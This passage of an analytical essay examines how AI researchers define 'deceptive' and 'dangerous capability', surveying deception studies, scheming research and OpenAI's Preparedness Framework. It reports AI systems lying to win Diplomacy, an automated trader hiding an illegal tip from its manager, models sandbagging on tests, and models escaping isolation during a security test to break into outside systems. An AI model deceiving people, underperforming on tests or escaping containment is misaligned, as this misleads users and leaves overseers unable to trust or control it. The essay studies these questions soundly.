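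Textbooks soon listed eight planets, and most people schooled since then have learned the new list. But some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they care more about its geology than its orbit. In 2024 Arizona, where Pluto was discovered, made it the official state planet. The new label "dwarf planet" also misleads people. Since a dwarf star is a star, they naturally suppose that a dwarf planet is a planet, but the union's definition excludes dwarf planets.

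Philosophers disagree about whether the vote changed the word's meaning. Pinder (2018), in *The Austerity Framework and Semantic Normativity*, explains why Cappelen thinks a vote alone couldn't have changed it. As an externalist, Cappelen thinks that nobody fully understands the outside influences on a word's meaning and no committee controls them. On this view, the astronomers were partly lucky if "planet" now means what they voted for.

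Cappelen still thinks people should try to improve meanings, just as they should try to reduce crime in Baltimore even if they are unlikely to have much effect. Pinder points out that it would be absurd for people to behave as if Baltimore's crime rate had fallen because a committee had decided what it should be, whereas the astronomers were right to use "planet" in the new way once they had voted, whether or not its meaning in English had changed.

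Pinder explains this by separating what a speaker means from what her words mean in her language. Someone who forgets the word "carafe" and asks for "the thingamajig of wine" means the carafe, although "thingamajig" doesn't mean that in English. Similarly, an astronomer can mean the new definition by "planet" from the day of the vote, and colleagues who know about the vote will understand her. Others take positions on either side of Cappelen's. According to Koslow, Steffen Koch thinks individuals can influence meanings over the long term, while Max Deutsch thinks they can't deliberately change them if that takes more than intending to use a word in a new way.

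Astronomers can communicate with one another without settling this dispute, as long as they know which definition their colleagues are using. Someone who hasn't heard of the definition will take the word in its usual sense, whatever the astronomer meant.

### What linguists know about changes of meaning

Koslow suggests studying how a new meaning spreads the way economists study whether a new product will sell. Nobody can predict what an individual speaker will do, but linguists have found general patterns. People prefer expressions that are easy to say, hard to misunderstand and unlikely to distract from the point. They also care about sounding like the people they want to be associated with.

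Deliberate changes sometimes succeed, as when "disabled" mostly replaced "handicapped". But in the nineteenth century, reformers proposed dozens of new pronouns for a person of unspecified sex, including "thon" and "hiser", and almost nobody used them. Speakers had been using "they" for this purpose for centuries, and this use became widespread only when social attitudes and ideas about grammar changed.

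Speakers tend to avoid giving one word two meanings that they could easily confuse, which is especially discouraging for people who want to redefine a word. In twelfth-century Gascon French, the words for "cat" and "rooster" both came to be pronounced "gat", which could cause confusion on a farm. Speakers kept "gat" for the cat and began to call the rooster by words that had meant "pheasant", "vicar" or "chick". A word can keep two meanings more easily when people use them in different settings. For example, "sheet" means a rope on a yacht and a piece of paper at a printer's, and sailors rarely confuse the two.

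Koslow infers that a new meaning usually will not replace a well-established one, even if it would be more useful. It may survive in conversations where nobody could mistake it for the old meaning. If it spreads further, speakers are likely to find another expression for what the word used to mean, because they still want to talk about it. In sixteenth-century England, for example, "cheese" came to cover many new varieties, and people who wanted the traditional soft kind began to ask for "cottage cheese" or "green cheese".

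Meanings also tend to change in small steps. "Shore" once applied only to the strip between high and low tide, where boats ran aground. As people began to visit the coast for pleasure, they used the word for the whole beach, and this gradually became an ordinary meaning. Koslow thinks large changes usually happen through a series of small ones, so someone who proposes a large change all at once is less likely to succeed.

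### Whether new senses of "deceptive" and "dangerous capability" would hold

The astronomers' definition had several advantages. A fairly small profession adopted it, teachers repeated it to every new class, and few people outside astronomy had much reason to decide for themselves what counts as a planet. "Innate" has had none of these advantages. The scientists who use it work in several fields with different interests and have never agreed on a definition, and parents and politicians also argue about what is inborn.

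"Deceptive" is more like "innate". It has a strong everyday use, and people often use it to blame someone. If moral considerations can affect whether people call Trait X innate, they could easily affect whether an evaluator calls a harmful chatbot deceptive, even if her definition doesn't mention harm. A small team could reduce this risk by practicing on the same cases and comparing similar programs side by side, with the definition in front of them. This would put them in much the same position as the researchers who read both versions of each story, whereas a shopper who sees a single verdict on a website is like those who read only one.

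Whether people keep to a new definition also depends on the setting. Biologists can call fireflies deceptive without much confusion because hardly anyone thinks of blaming an insect. Their use of "deceptive" stays separate from the everyday one, like the use of "sheet" on a yacht. But a sales chatbot speaks English to customers and does a job that a shop assistant might otherwise do. People talk about chatbots and shop assistants in the same conversations, where the functional and intentional senses are easy to confuse. Koslow's account suggests that the functional sense would then stay within research teams, or that people would start saying "lying" or "deliberately deceptive" when they meant the intentional sense. A separate label such as "deception-1" would avoid some of this confusion among specialists.

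People are more likely to keep to a definition of "dangerous capability". AI evaluators use the phrase, roughly, for something a system can do that could contribute to serious harm. Few people use it in everyday life, so evaluators have less old usage to overcome, and an unfamiliar phrase may prompt a reader to look for a definition. But readers can also guess at a meaning from the two familiar words, as they do with "dwarf planet". They may suppose that a system with a dangerous capability is likely to use it, or that a system is safe if tests found no dangerous capabilities, though it could still harm people in ways the tests didn't cover.

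A definition at the back of an evaluation report probably won't prevent these inferences, because readers will draw them when they reach the verdict. Evaluators would do better to put any warning beside the verdict.

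## What "deceptive" means in biology and in AI research

Biologists who study deceptive signals mostly want to explain how those signals evolved. Natural selection can favor a signal because of its effects, whether or not the animal sending it understands those effects. Biologists therefore defined deception without mentioning intention, which let them study it in fireflies without first determining whether fireflies intend to deceive.

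Many AI researchers have adopted this approach, partly because they can't agree on whether programs have beliefs and intentions. Others want a definition that includes beliefs and intentions, because they think what a program will do next depends on both.

### Deception without intention

In the 1970s and 1980s, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described animal signals as ways of influencing what other animals do. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, restates the definition of deception that came out of this tradition. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

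- A receiver responds to the signal as if it meant that X is the case.
- X is not the case.
- The response benefits the signaller.

When a hunting *Photuris* female answers a male, X is the presence of a female of his own species, and her benefit is a possible meal. The conditions help explain why the trick keeps working. As long as most such replies come from real mates, a male that ignored them all would escape the predator but leave no offspring.

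Philosophers disagree about the benefit condition. Brian Skyrms, who models signalling with game theory, proposed in 2010 that misinformation is deceptive when animals send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. In 2018 Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte argued that standard definitions of this kind are inadequate, because a deceiver needn't gain directly and its target needn't lose. In their view, deception depends on whether something has the function of causing misinformation.

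Suppose a bird mistakes a falling leaf for a hawk and gives an alarm call. The rest of the flock flees, and the bird eats the food they leave behind. All three conditions in the list hold, but the bird only made a mistake. If alarm calls spread because they warned birds about real hawks, misinforming the flock isn't their function, and the call isn't deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's account. Hunting fireflies have a low success rate, but on the same account a female's reply can be deceptive even when no male comes close enough to catch, because such replies have the function of misleading males.

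Defenders of the benefit condition can exclude the mistaken alarm by requiring a regular pattern, as Skyrms does. They can also handle some cases where the deceiver seems to gain nothing. A plover that drags its wing as if it were broken may lead a fox away from its chicks, at some risk to itself. Biologists can still say the plover benefits, because they count anything that helps an animal leave more descendants as a benefit.

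That technical sense of "benefit" has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot, which has no descendants. Researchers who apply the definition to AI have to choose a substitute, such as the reward a program receives in training or the money it earns for a shop.

### Four definitions for AI systems

Some researchers who build deceptive programs don't define the word. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition. Researchers who do define it do so in very different ways.

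In an earlier survey also called *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) defined deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. "Systematically" excludes isolated errors. The outcome might be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating a text. They don't require a program to have beliefs or goals, only to behave regularly in ways that make sense as a means to such an outcome.

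Park and colleagues give the example of CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England against any invasion there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO hadn't simply changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before making the promise to England.

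They also include language models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Repeating a misconception is harder to accept as deception, because nothing seems to depend on whether the reader believes it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes further and counts any output that reliably misleads others as deceptive, even when the cause is a system's inaccurate model of the world. The honest shop assistant with the faulty stock record would be deceptive by that standard if he were a program and kept repeating his mistake.

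Also in 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors published a definition that draws on philosophers' accounts of human deception. In Starace and colleagues' restatement, one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold. The deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision, which excludes accidents. The other agent believes the claim and it is false, which excludes failed attempts. And the deceiver doesn't believe the claim, which excludes honest mistakes. The deceiver needn't say anything false, so the assistant who moves stock out of sight and truthfully reports two units on the shelf can still count as deceiving.

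The 2025 survey *AI Deception* adapts the biological definition. The receiver's action must actually or potentially benefit the signaller and be a rational response to what the receiver believes. The receiver's belief may be true, but it must conflict with the signaller's own. *AI Deception* says it avoids attributing intention to programs, but this last condition requires the signaller to have a belief, which the biological definition doesn't.

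It also has the odd consequence that a true statement may be deceptive. Suppose a stock record wrongly shows forty units when the warehouse holds two, and a chatbot that relies on the record tells a customer "two" to hurry her. She ends up with a true belief that conflicts with the chatbot's, so the chatbot may count as deceiving her. Most people in Kneer's experiment didn't count a true statement as deceiving anyone.

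*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) adapts psychologists' definition of human deception. It says that a language model deceives if it deliberately attempts to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. A lie that nobody believes still counts, because the definition requires only an attempt.

The table applies the four definitions to the test cases, assuming that the receivers act on the false messages and that both chatbots' falsehoods increase sales.

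| Definition | Shop assistant who lies | Firefly | Sales chatbot | Chatbot that contains the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if he does it regularly | Yes, if the male has a false belief | Yes | Yes |
| Ward's 2023 definition | Yes | Unclear | Depends on whether training counts as part of its choice | Depends on this too, and on how it uses the figure |
| The 2025 survey *AI Deception* | Yes | Only if she has a belief for his to conflict with | Unclear, because the survey gives two tests | Yes, if the figure counts as a belief |
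| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No evidence of an attempt | No | Only if it believes the figure and misleads deliberately |

Park and colleagues treat the two chatbots alike because both regularly cause false beliefs that lead to sales, whatever is inside them. Their definition fits the shop assistant less well, because a single lie is a clear case of deception in ordinary English but isn't systematic. This matters little for their purpose, which is to identify risks from programs that talk to many people.

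Ward's definition clearly includes the assistant, who lies to get the customer to buy and doesn't believe what he says. The sales chatbot is a less clear case. It would say "two" whatever the warehouse held, so it doesn't believe that there are two, and it meets the condition on belief simply by being ignorant. But Starace and colleagues adapt that condition for algorithms by requiring that the program would behave differently if the claim were true. The chatbot wouldn't, so this small change of wording excludes it.

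The 2025 survey is unclear about the sales chatbot for a different reason. The program doesn't represent the stock, so it has no belief that the customer's belief could conflict with. But the survey also says that a repeated error becomes deception if it shows three signs of strategy: it becomes more likely as its reward increases, recurs in similar situations, and changes what receivers believe and do. "Only two left" probably shows all three, since training made it more common by rewarding sales.

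Wu and colleagues' definition excludes the sales chatbot because the program doesn't consider anything about the stock false. To apply the definition to the chatbot that contains the true figure, someone would have to show that "forty" works as a belief and that the program outputs "two" in order to mislead.

### Why people describe Ward's definition in opposite ways

Starace and colleagues call Ward's definition functional and "behavioral rather than mentalistic", and chose it partly because it doesn't depend on claims about a program's mental states. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) say the same definition requires a speaker to intentionally communicate something false that the speaker doesn't believe. They warn that some definitions of deception may treat programs too much like people, and follow Park and colleagues in looking only at observable behavior.

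The descriptions differ because Ward's definition uses "intentionally" in a technical sense. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test for this by asking whether the agent would still want to act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She wouldn't want to water them if they were guaranteed to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is an unintended side effect.

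The same test works for a program whose score depends only on sales. Suppose saying "two left" leads to a purchase in 30 conversations out of 100, and giving the true figure leads to a purchase in 10. If the true answer were guaranteed to produce purchases in the same 30 conversations, the program would score just as well by telling the truth. The purchases are therefore its reason for the falsehood, and it intends them. Some customers may also tell their friends that the shop is running out. If they were guaranteed to do so after a truthful answer, the program would still make only 10 sales, so it doesn't intend the gossip.

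We can do this calculation without knowing whether the program has a mind, which is why Starace and colleagues call the definition behavioral. But Ward and colleagues also give a subjective version of the test, in which intentions depend on how the agent represents the world. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Someone thinking of this version can reasonably say that the definition is about what an agent believes and wants.

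Ward and colleagues show that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it keeps choosing the best available action when circumstances change. The finished sales chatbot isn't robustly optimal, because if truthful answers began to sell just as well, it would keep saying "two" until somebody retrained it. It intends the purchases if its training counts as part of how it chooses, but if only the finished program counts, its behavior gives no evidence that it intends them. The same problem arises for a firefly if evolution, not the individual female, adjusted the signal to the prey.

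Starace and colleagues offer another possibility, that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason an algorithm was designed the way it was. The intention then seems to belong to the developer, so a customer who reads that the chatbot "intentionally" caused her purchase may blame the wrong party.

Chalmers would tell both groups of researchers to stop using "intention" and state the test. They could then agree on what the program does when sales no longer depend on the falsehood. The test may be an excellent replacement, in Carnap's sense, for the ordinary concept, but anyone reporting its results to shoppers would have to explain the test.

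### Testing for a deliberate attempt

Wu and colleagues tried to measure deception when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They gave language models puzzles that list direct contacts between invented people, with rules that allow contact to pass along a chain. The model has to say whether one person can reach another. In some puzzles, a link in the chain is missing.

Their score for deceptive intention compares a model's accuracy on the two kinds of puzzle. If a model answers 90% of the complete chains correctly but 45% of the broken ones, the basic score is the natural logarithm of 0.90/0.45, or about 0.69. A model that is equally accurate on both kinds gets a score of 0. A score far from 0 is supposed to indicate a hidden objective, such as a preference for completing paths.

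Wu and colleagues score deceptive behavior as the proportion of conversations in which a model gets a long puzzle wrong but correctly answers a shorter question that depends on the same fact. They treat the short answer as the model's belief and the long answer as what it chose to say, because psychologists have found that people are more likely to reveal what they believe when a question takes little mental effort. They also ask each question in a logically reversed form, so that a general preference for the word "yes" cancels out.

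They accept that neither score is enough by itself. A model could get a high intention score from a consistent mistake, and a high behavior score from guessing at hard puzzles. They think high values of both are strong evidence of deception, but a model that loses track of long chains and tends to treat them as complete would also score high on both. For most of the 16 models they tested, the two scores rose together as the puzzles got harder, which we would also expect from a model that was losing track.

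### From a false output to its cause

In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov criticizes this study and several others for inferring too much from what a model says. He imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and doesn't admit it. Anyone who looked only at those cases would conclude that the program was hiding its cheating, but the second toss doesn't depend on the first or on what the user believes.

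Real language models are more complicated, but many also involve chance. A model scores each possible next word or part of a word, and a separate step selects one, often partly at random. Shkolnikov ran experiments on two models, Gemma and Qwen, whose scores he could read before the selection step. He used the experiments to separate four things researchers might confuse.

A model's later report may not reveal an earlier decision. He told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and couldn't have made different choices. When he later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options. When he instead told the model that its secret choice was number 8, it gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. He therefore doubts that a model's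 answer to an easy follow-up question shows what it believed during the harder one.

A model may also give a false answer when it scored the true one higher. He showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it had more than five. The models often scored the true answer higher, but the random step could still select the false one. When the selection rule allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false.

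A model can favor a false answer for reasons other than that it will mislead someone. To test this, Shkolnikov adapted a story in which an automated trader called Alpha receives an illegal tip, uses it and has to report to a manager called Amy, who knows about the tip in one version but not in another. When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. Since only her knowledge had changed, this is evidence that the models were responding to whether they could mislead her.

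Finally, a model may not have come up with the deceptive strategy itself. When the prompt gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip, adding an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Where the prompt didn't supply the strategy, the models could still have learned it from human writing.

Shkolnikov thinks Park and colleagues' broad definition is useful for classifying risks. A poker program's bluffs, a flattering chatbot and a model that repeats misconceptions can all give people false beliefs, and a regulator may want to consider them together. But the definition is too broad to explain why a model gave a particular answer. A model might say something false because the same error appears throughout its training text, or because the falsehood will mislead the reader. Correcting the training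 text could help in the first case but do nothing in the second.

The experiment with Amy gives the best evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but its results depended heavily on wording. For positively worded questions, Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. For negatively worded questions, the increases were only 8 and 1. A follow-up experiment on how to describe her beliefs was inconclusive. One researcher's tests of two models can't show how common such mechanisms are.

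A model can deceive without having invented the strategy, just as a swindler who learned his trick from his father still deceives people. Shkolnikov accepts this, since his definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. He uses the origin of the objective to decide whether a model has agency of its own, and he doesn't think any existing experiment has shown such agency.

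### Scheming, acting and harm

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, raised similar doubts about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Observers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting his signs without realizing it.

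Summerfield and colleagues think researchers on scheming also rely too much on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and use words such as "pretending" and "willing" without enough evidence. In their view, an agent deceives only if it misleads another agent while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts, a definition that would exclude the sales chatbot.

They give the example of a model playing an assistant at an electric-vehicle company. It wrote favorable comments about the company on request, then didn't mention the request when an auditor asked about unethical instructions. The researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have treated the request as unethical, in which case it had nothing to hide.

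They also compare language models to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. Nobody concludes from his performance that he wants to hurt people or will do so after the show. Many experiments similarly give a model a role and a goal, then leave it with few ways to reach the goal except blackmail or concealment. The results show what the model can produce, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do in an ordinary job.

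One reply is that harm doesn't depend on intention. Park and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that debates about beliefs and goals shouldn't delay research or protective measures. Even someone who thinks language models only predict the next word can check whether those predictions leave people with true or false beliefs.

This is a good reason to protect customers from the sales chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot schemes. If the shop's manager thinks it schemes, he may look for secret plans when he should be changing what the training rewards. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of a danger shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for claiming it has arrived, though they don't deny that falsehoods can do harm or that future systems might scheme.

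They are less convincing when they discuss models that can scheme but have no tendency to do so. They accept that such a model creates a risk but think it is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But instructions can also cause harm. Shkolnikov discusses models that, while taking a cybersecurity test, escaped their intended isolation and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The test had supplied their objective, and he sees no evidence that they had malicious or deceptive goals of their own, but the people responsible for those systems still had to deal with the break-in.

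### What a deception rate says about future conduct

DeLeeuw and colleagues had language models play a game with hidden roles, in which lying about their role could help them win. In the main version, all 38 models lied at least once, but each model played between 2 and 30 games. A model that lies in one game out of ten has a 19% chance of lying at least once in 2 games, and a 96% chance in 30. The result therefore shows that all these models can lie in such a game, but not that they are equally likely to.

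A more precise rate would still support different predictions under different definitions. If an evaluator uses Park and colleagues' definition and finds that a chatbot deceives customers in 20% of conversations, the shop can expect about 20% of similar customers to end up with false beliefs, which may be enough to estimate refunds. The shop can't infer that the chatbot has the right figure, or that it would mislead people about anything else.

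Suppose two chatbots each give a false stock figure in 20 conversations out of 100. The first always scores the true figure higher, and its false answers come from random selection. The second scores the false figure higher whenever a customer hesitates, and 20 customers hesitate. If engineers make both chatbots always choose their highest-scoring answer, the first stops giving false figures and the second still gives 20. The engineers couldn't have predicted this difference from the original rate alone.

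The other definitions support predictions about how a program will respond to particular changes. If a program meets the biological definition because its training rewarded profitable falsehoods, retraining it with a reward for accuracy should make those falsehoods less common. If it intends sales in Ward's technical sense and can adapt, it will have no reason to prefer a falsehood once the truth sells just as well. If it meets Wu and colleagues' definition, better stock records are unlikely to reduce its falsehoods.

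None of these verdicts shows that a program will deceive people when given a different job. To find out, an evaluator would have to change the role, the customers and the rewards, and see how often the program still misleads people.

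## What "dangerous capability" means in AI evaluation

A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know what the system could do if someone misused it, including things it has never done. Evaluators call the most worrying of these abilities "dangerous capabilities". Examples include finding unknown flaws in widely used software and helping someone make a biological weapon.

Both "capability" and "dangerous" are hard to define. A system that fails a test may still be able to do the task, and whether an ability is dangerous depends partly on things outside the system, such as who uses it and how well its targets protect themselves.

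### Having an ability and showing it

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) think AI evaluators often ignore the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. They illustrate the distinction with Kevin, who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He gets many of them wrong today because the light is poor, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a language model may do much better on a test when the prompt contains a few solved examples, and it would be odd to say that the model loses an ability whenever someone leaves them out.

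Evaluators could say instead that a model is able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in the field assume something like this. This definition allows for the poor light, but it also counts successes that don't show the ability. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding anything. Similarly, Kevin could get every vase right because he had memorized their labels. Models can also memorize answers, since test questions often appear in their training text.

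Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by adapting an old idea from philosophy, that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

They call the "if" part "trying", though they don't mean that the model has a will. Evaluators can test for it by changing the input. A model that is adding should change its answer when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?", but not when it becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that has to output 57 fails the first check because its answer can't change.

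Harding and Sharadin accept that this test has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same behavior in every condition, and for a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. Evaluators may then have to look at what happens inside the model.

### A model that fails until somebody changes the prompt

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and ask it to find each flaw. They count an answer as an attempt if it changes when they move the flaw and stays the same when they rename the variables. The numbers below are invented, but the changes in them follow Harding and Sharadin's account of prompting and training.

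| Condition | Attempts | Flaws found | Success over all 100 programs | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 40 | 24 | 24% | 60% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 90 | 54 | 54% | 60% |
| Solved examples and a request to reason step by step | 90 | 81 | 81% | 90% |
| The same prompt, after training to refuse such requests | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

The solved examples help by getting the model to look for flaws instead of, say, summarizing the program. Step-by-step reasoning, unlike the examples, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. If the evaluators regard 90% as reliable, they should say that the model was already able to find such flaws when it scored 24%.

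The last row shows what can happen when a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves a model's abilities in place and makes the model less likely to use them. Their evidence is that carefully designed prompts, or a little further training, can bring the harmful behavior back. But ten attempts are a small sample, and the evaluators should check that the model didn't attempt only the ten easiest programs.

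Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as, strictly speaking, a new model, because training changes its parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs). But they think that if a little training is enough to produce an ability, the original model probably already had it. If no prompt had raised the success rate above 5% and only long training did, it would be more natural to say the training created the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering a model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

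A harder case is a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could get it to look for a flaw. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can't do the task any more. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some reasonable probability of producing the relevant output. That would fit the ordinary meaning of "can" better, although evaluators would struggle to show that no prompt works.

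A perfect content filter is different because it blocks harmful outputs from outside the model. According to Harding and Sharadin, the model keeps its general ability, but the product that customers use lacks it. This distinction would matter if someone stole the model without the filter.

Other researchers define capability differently to suit their own purposes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it is above a set minimum, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses capability to decide which training data to add. It defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions, because a single failure might be due to an ambiguous question.

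*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures performance when the model works unaided, when evaluators supply correct results for the earlier steps, and when they supply false ones. Suppose a shop's chatbot has to look up the stock before accepting an order, and it decides correctly in 50% of cases unaided but in 95% when given the right stock figure. An engineer then knows that most of the errors come from the lookup. Someone worried about misuse has more reason to use the conditional analysis, because a determined user will keep looking for a better prompt.

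### Dangerous for whom, and compared with what

A model that can't write malware by itself may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. Harding and Sharadin therefore separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, includes both kinds of ability. It covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two levels of capability in each of three areas.

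| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
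| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

The user matters most in the first row. A model might teach a novice a great deal and an expert nothing, so the test result depends on who takes part. Researchers also disagree about whether such a test measures capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of a deployed system's effects, which typically measure how its assistance changes what people achieve. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns this kind of change.

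In the second row, a model's level depends partly on the targets' defenses. If the owners of critical systems fixed enough flaws, a model could fall below the Critical level without changing.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. If it used current tools instead, a rival's release could make an OpenAI model seem less dangerous, even though a novice could do just as much harm with it as before. A separate rule allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it remains more protective than the other developer.

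"Dangerous" therefore describes a relation between a model, its users and the world around them. A claim about that relation can still be true or false. OpenAI chose a novice with the tools of 2021 as the baseline, but whether the model gives that novice meaningful help beyond those tools has to be tested by experiment.

### What the two levels commit OpenAI to do

When a model reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls to protect the model and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways before employees use it on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it lists only the security controls. When a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and commits to halting further development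 until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI tries to test competence, not everyday performance. Its evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available software tools. The company still treats the result as a minimum, because somebody may later find a better method. It also prepares for "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If its evaluators can't overcome this, they assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has reached the level, using all the evidence, not just a test score.

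When a model uses tools, it is less clear what has the capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and count most tools as background conditions. But they think a sufficiently complex arrangement of tools is better seen as part of a new model. On that view, some claims about what Astra can do are about a larger system that contains it.

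### Classifying a model as a precaution

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's scores on one kind of hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, which, as a precaution, it treated as High.

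Astra went through more stages. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this possibility alone led the company to monitor every use of Astra with tools.

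On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are much better evidence than the perfect score, which memory might explain. But it still took some judgment to get from these examples to "many" critical systems.

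These announcements are about different things. "Astra meets the Critical threshold" is about what Astra can do, and is false if Astra lacks the capability. "We cannot rule out Critical capability" is about OpenAI's evidence, and can be true even if the model lacks the capability. "We are treating this model as High" describes a policy, which may have been wise even if OpenAI later discovers that the model fell short of High.

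A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, L the loss to expect if it does and nobody adds safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth adding when

p × L > C.

If p is 0.1, L is $500 million and C is $20 million, the expected loss is $50 million, which is more than C, so the company should add them. It would be right to treat the model as High even though it probably isn't.

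But the levels are more than policies. OpenAI said when it introduced them that they "map to specific operational commitments", and it presumably chose them with those commitments in mind. Iowa's commission similarly chose its three-hour rule for smells because officials needed a rule, but whether a given smell had lasted three hours was still a matter of fact. Whether a model meets OpenAI's description is also a matter of fact, though the description is less exact than the three-hour rule.

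Using one label for both the fact and the policy can mislead people about how fast models improve. The seven months between the first High model and the first Critical one partly reflect how cautious OpenAI was, because it applied the first label as a precaution and the second because of a finding. People can also confuse capability with risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the framework, but OpenAI had said that Astra had a Critical capability and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

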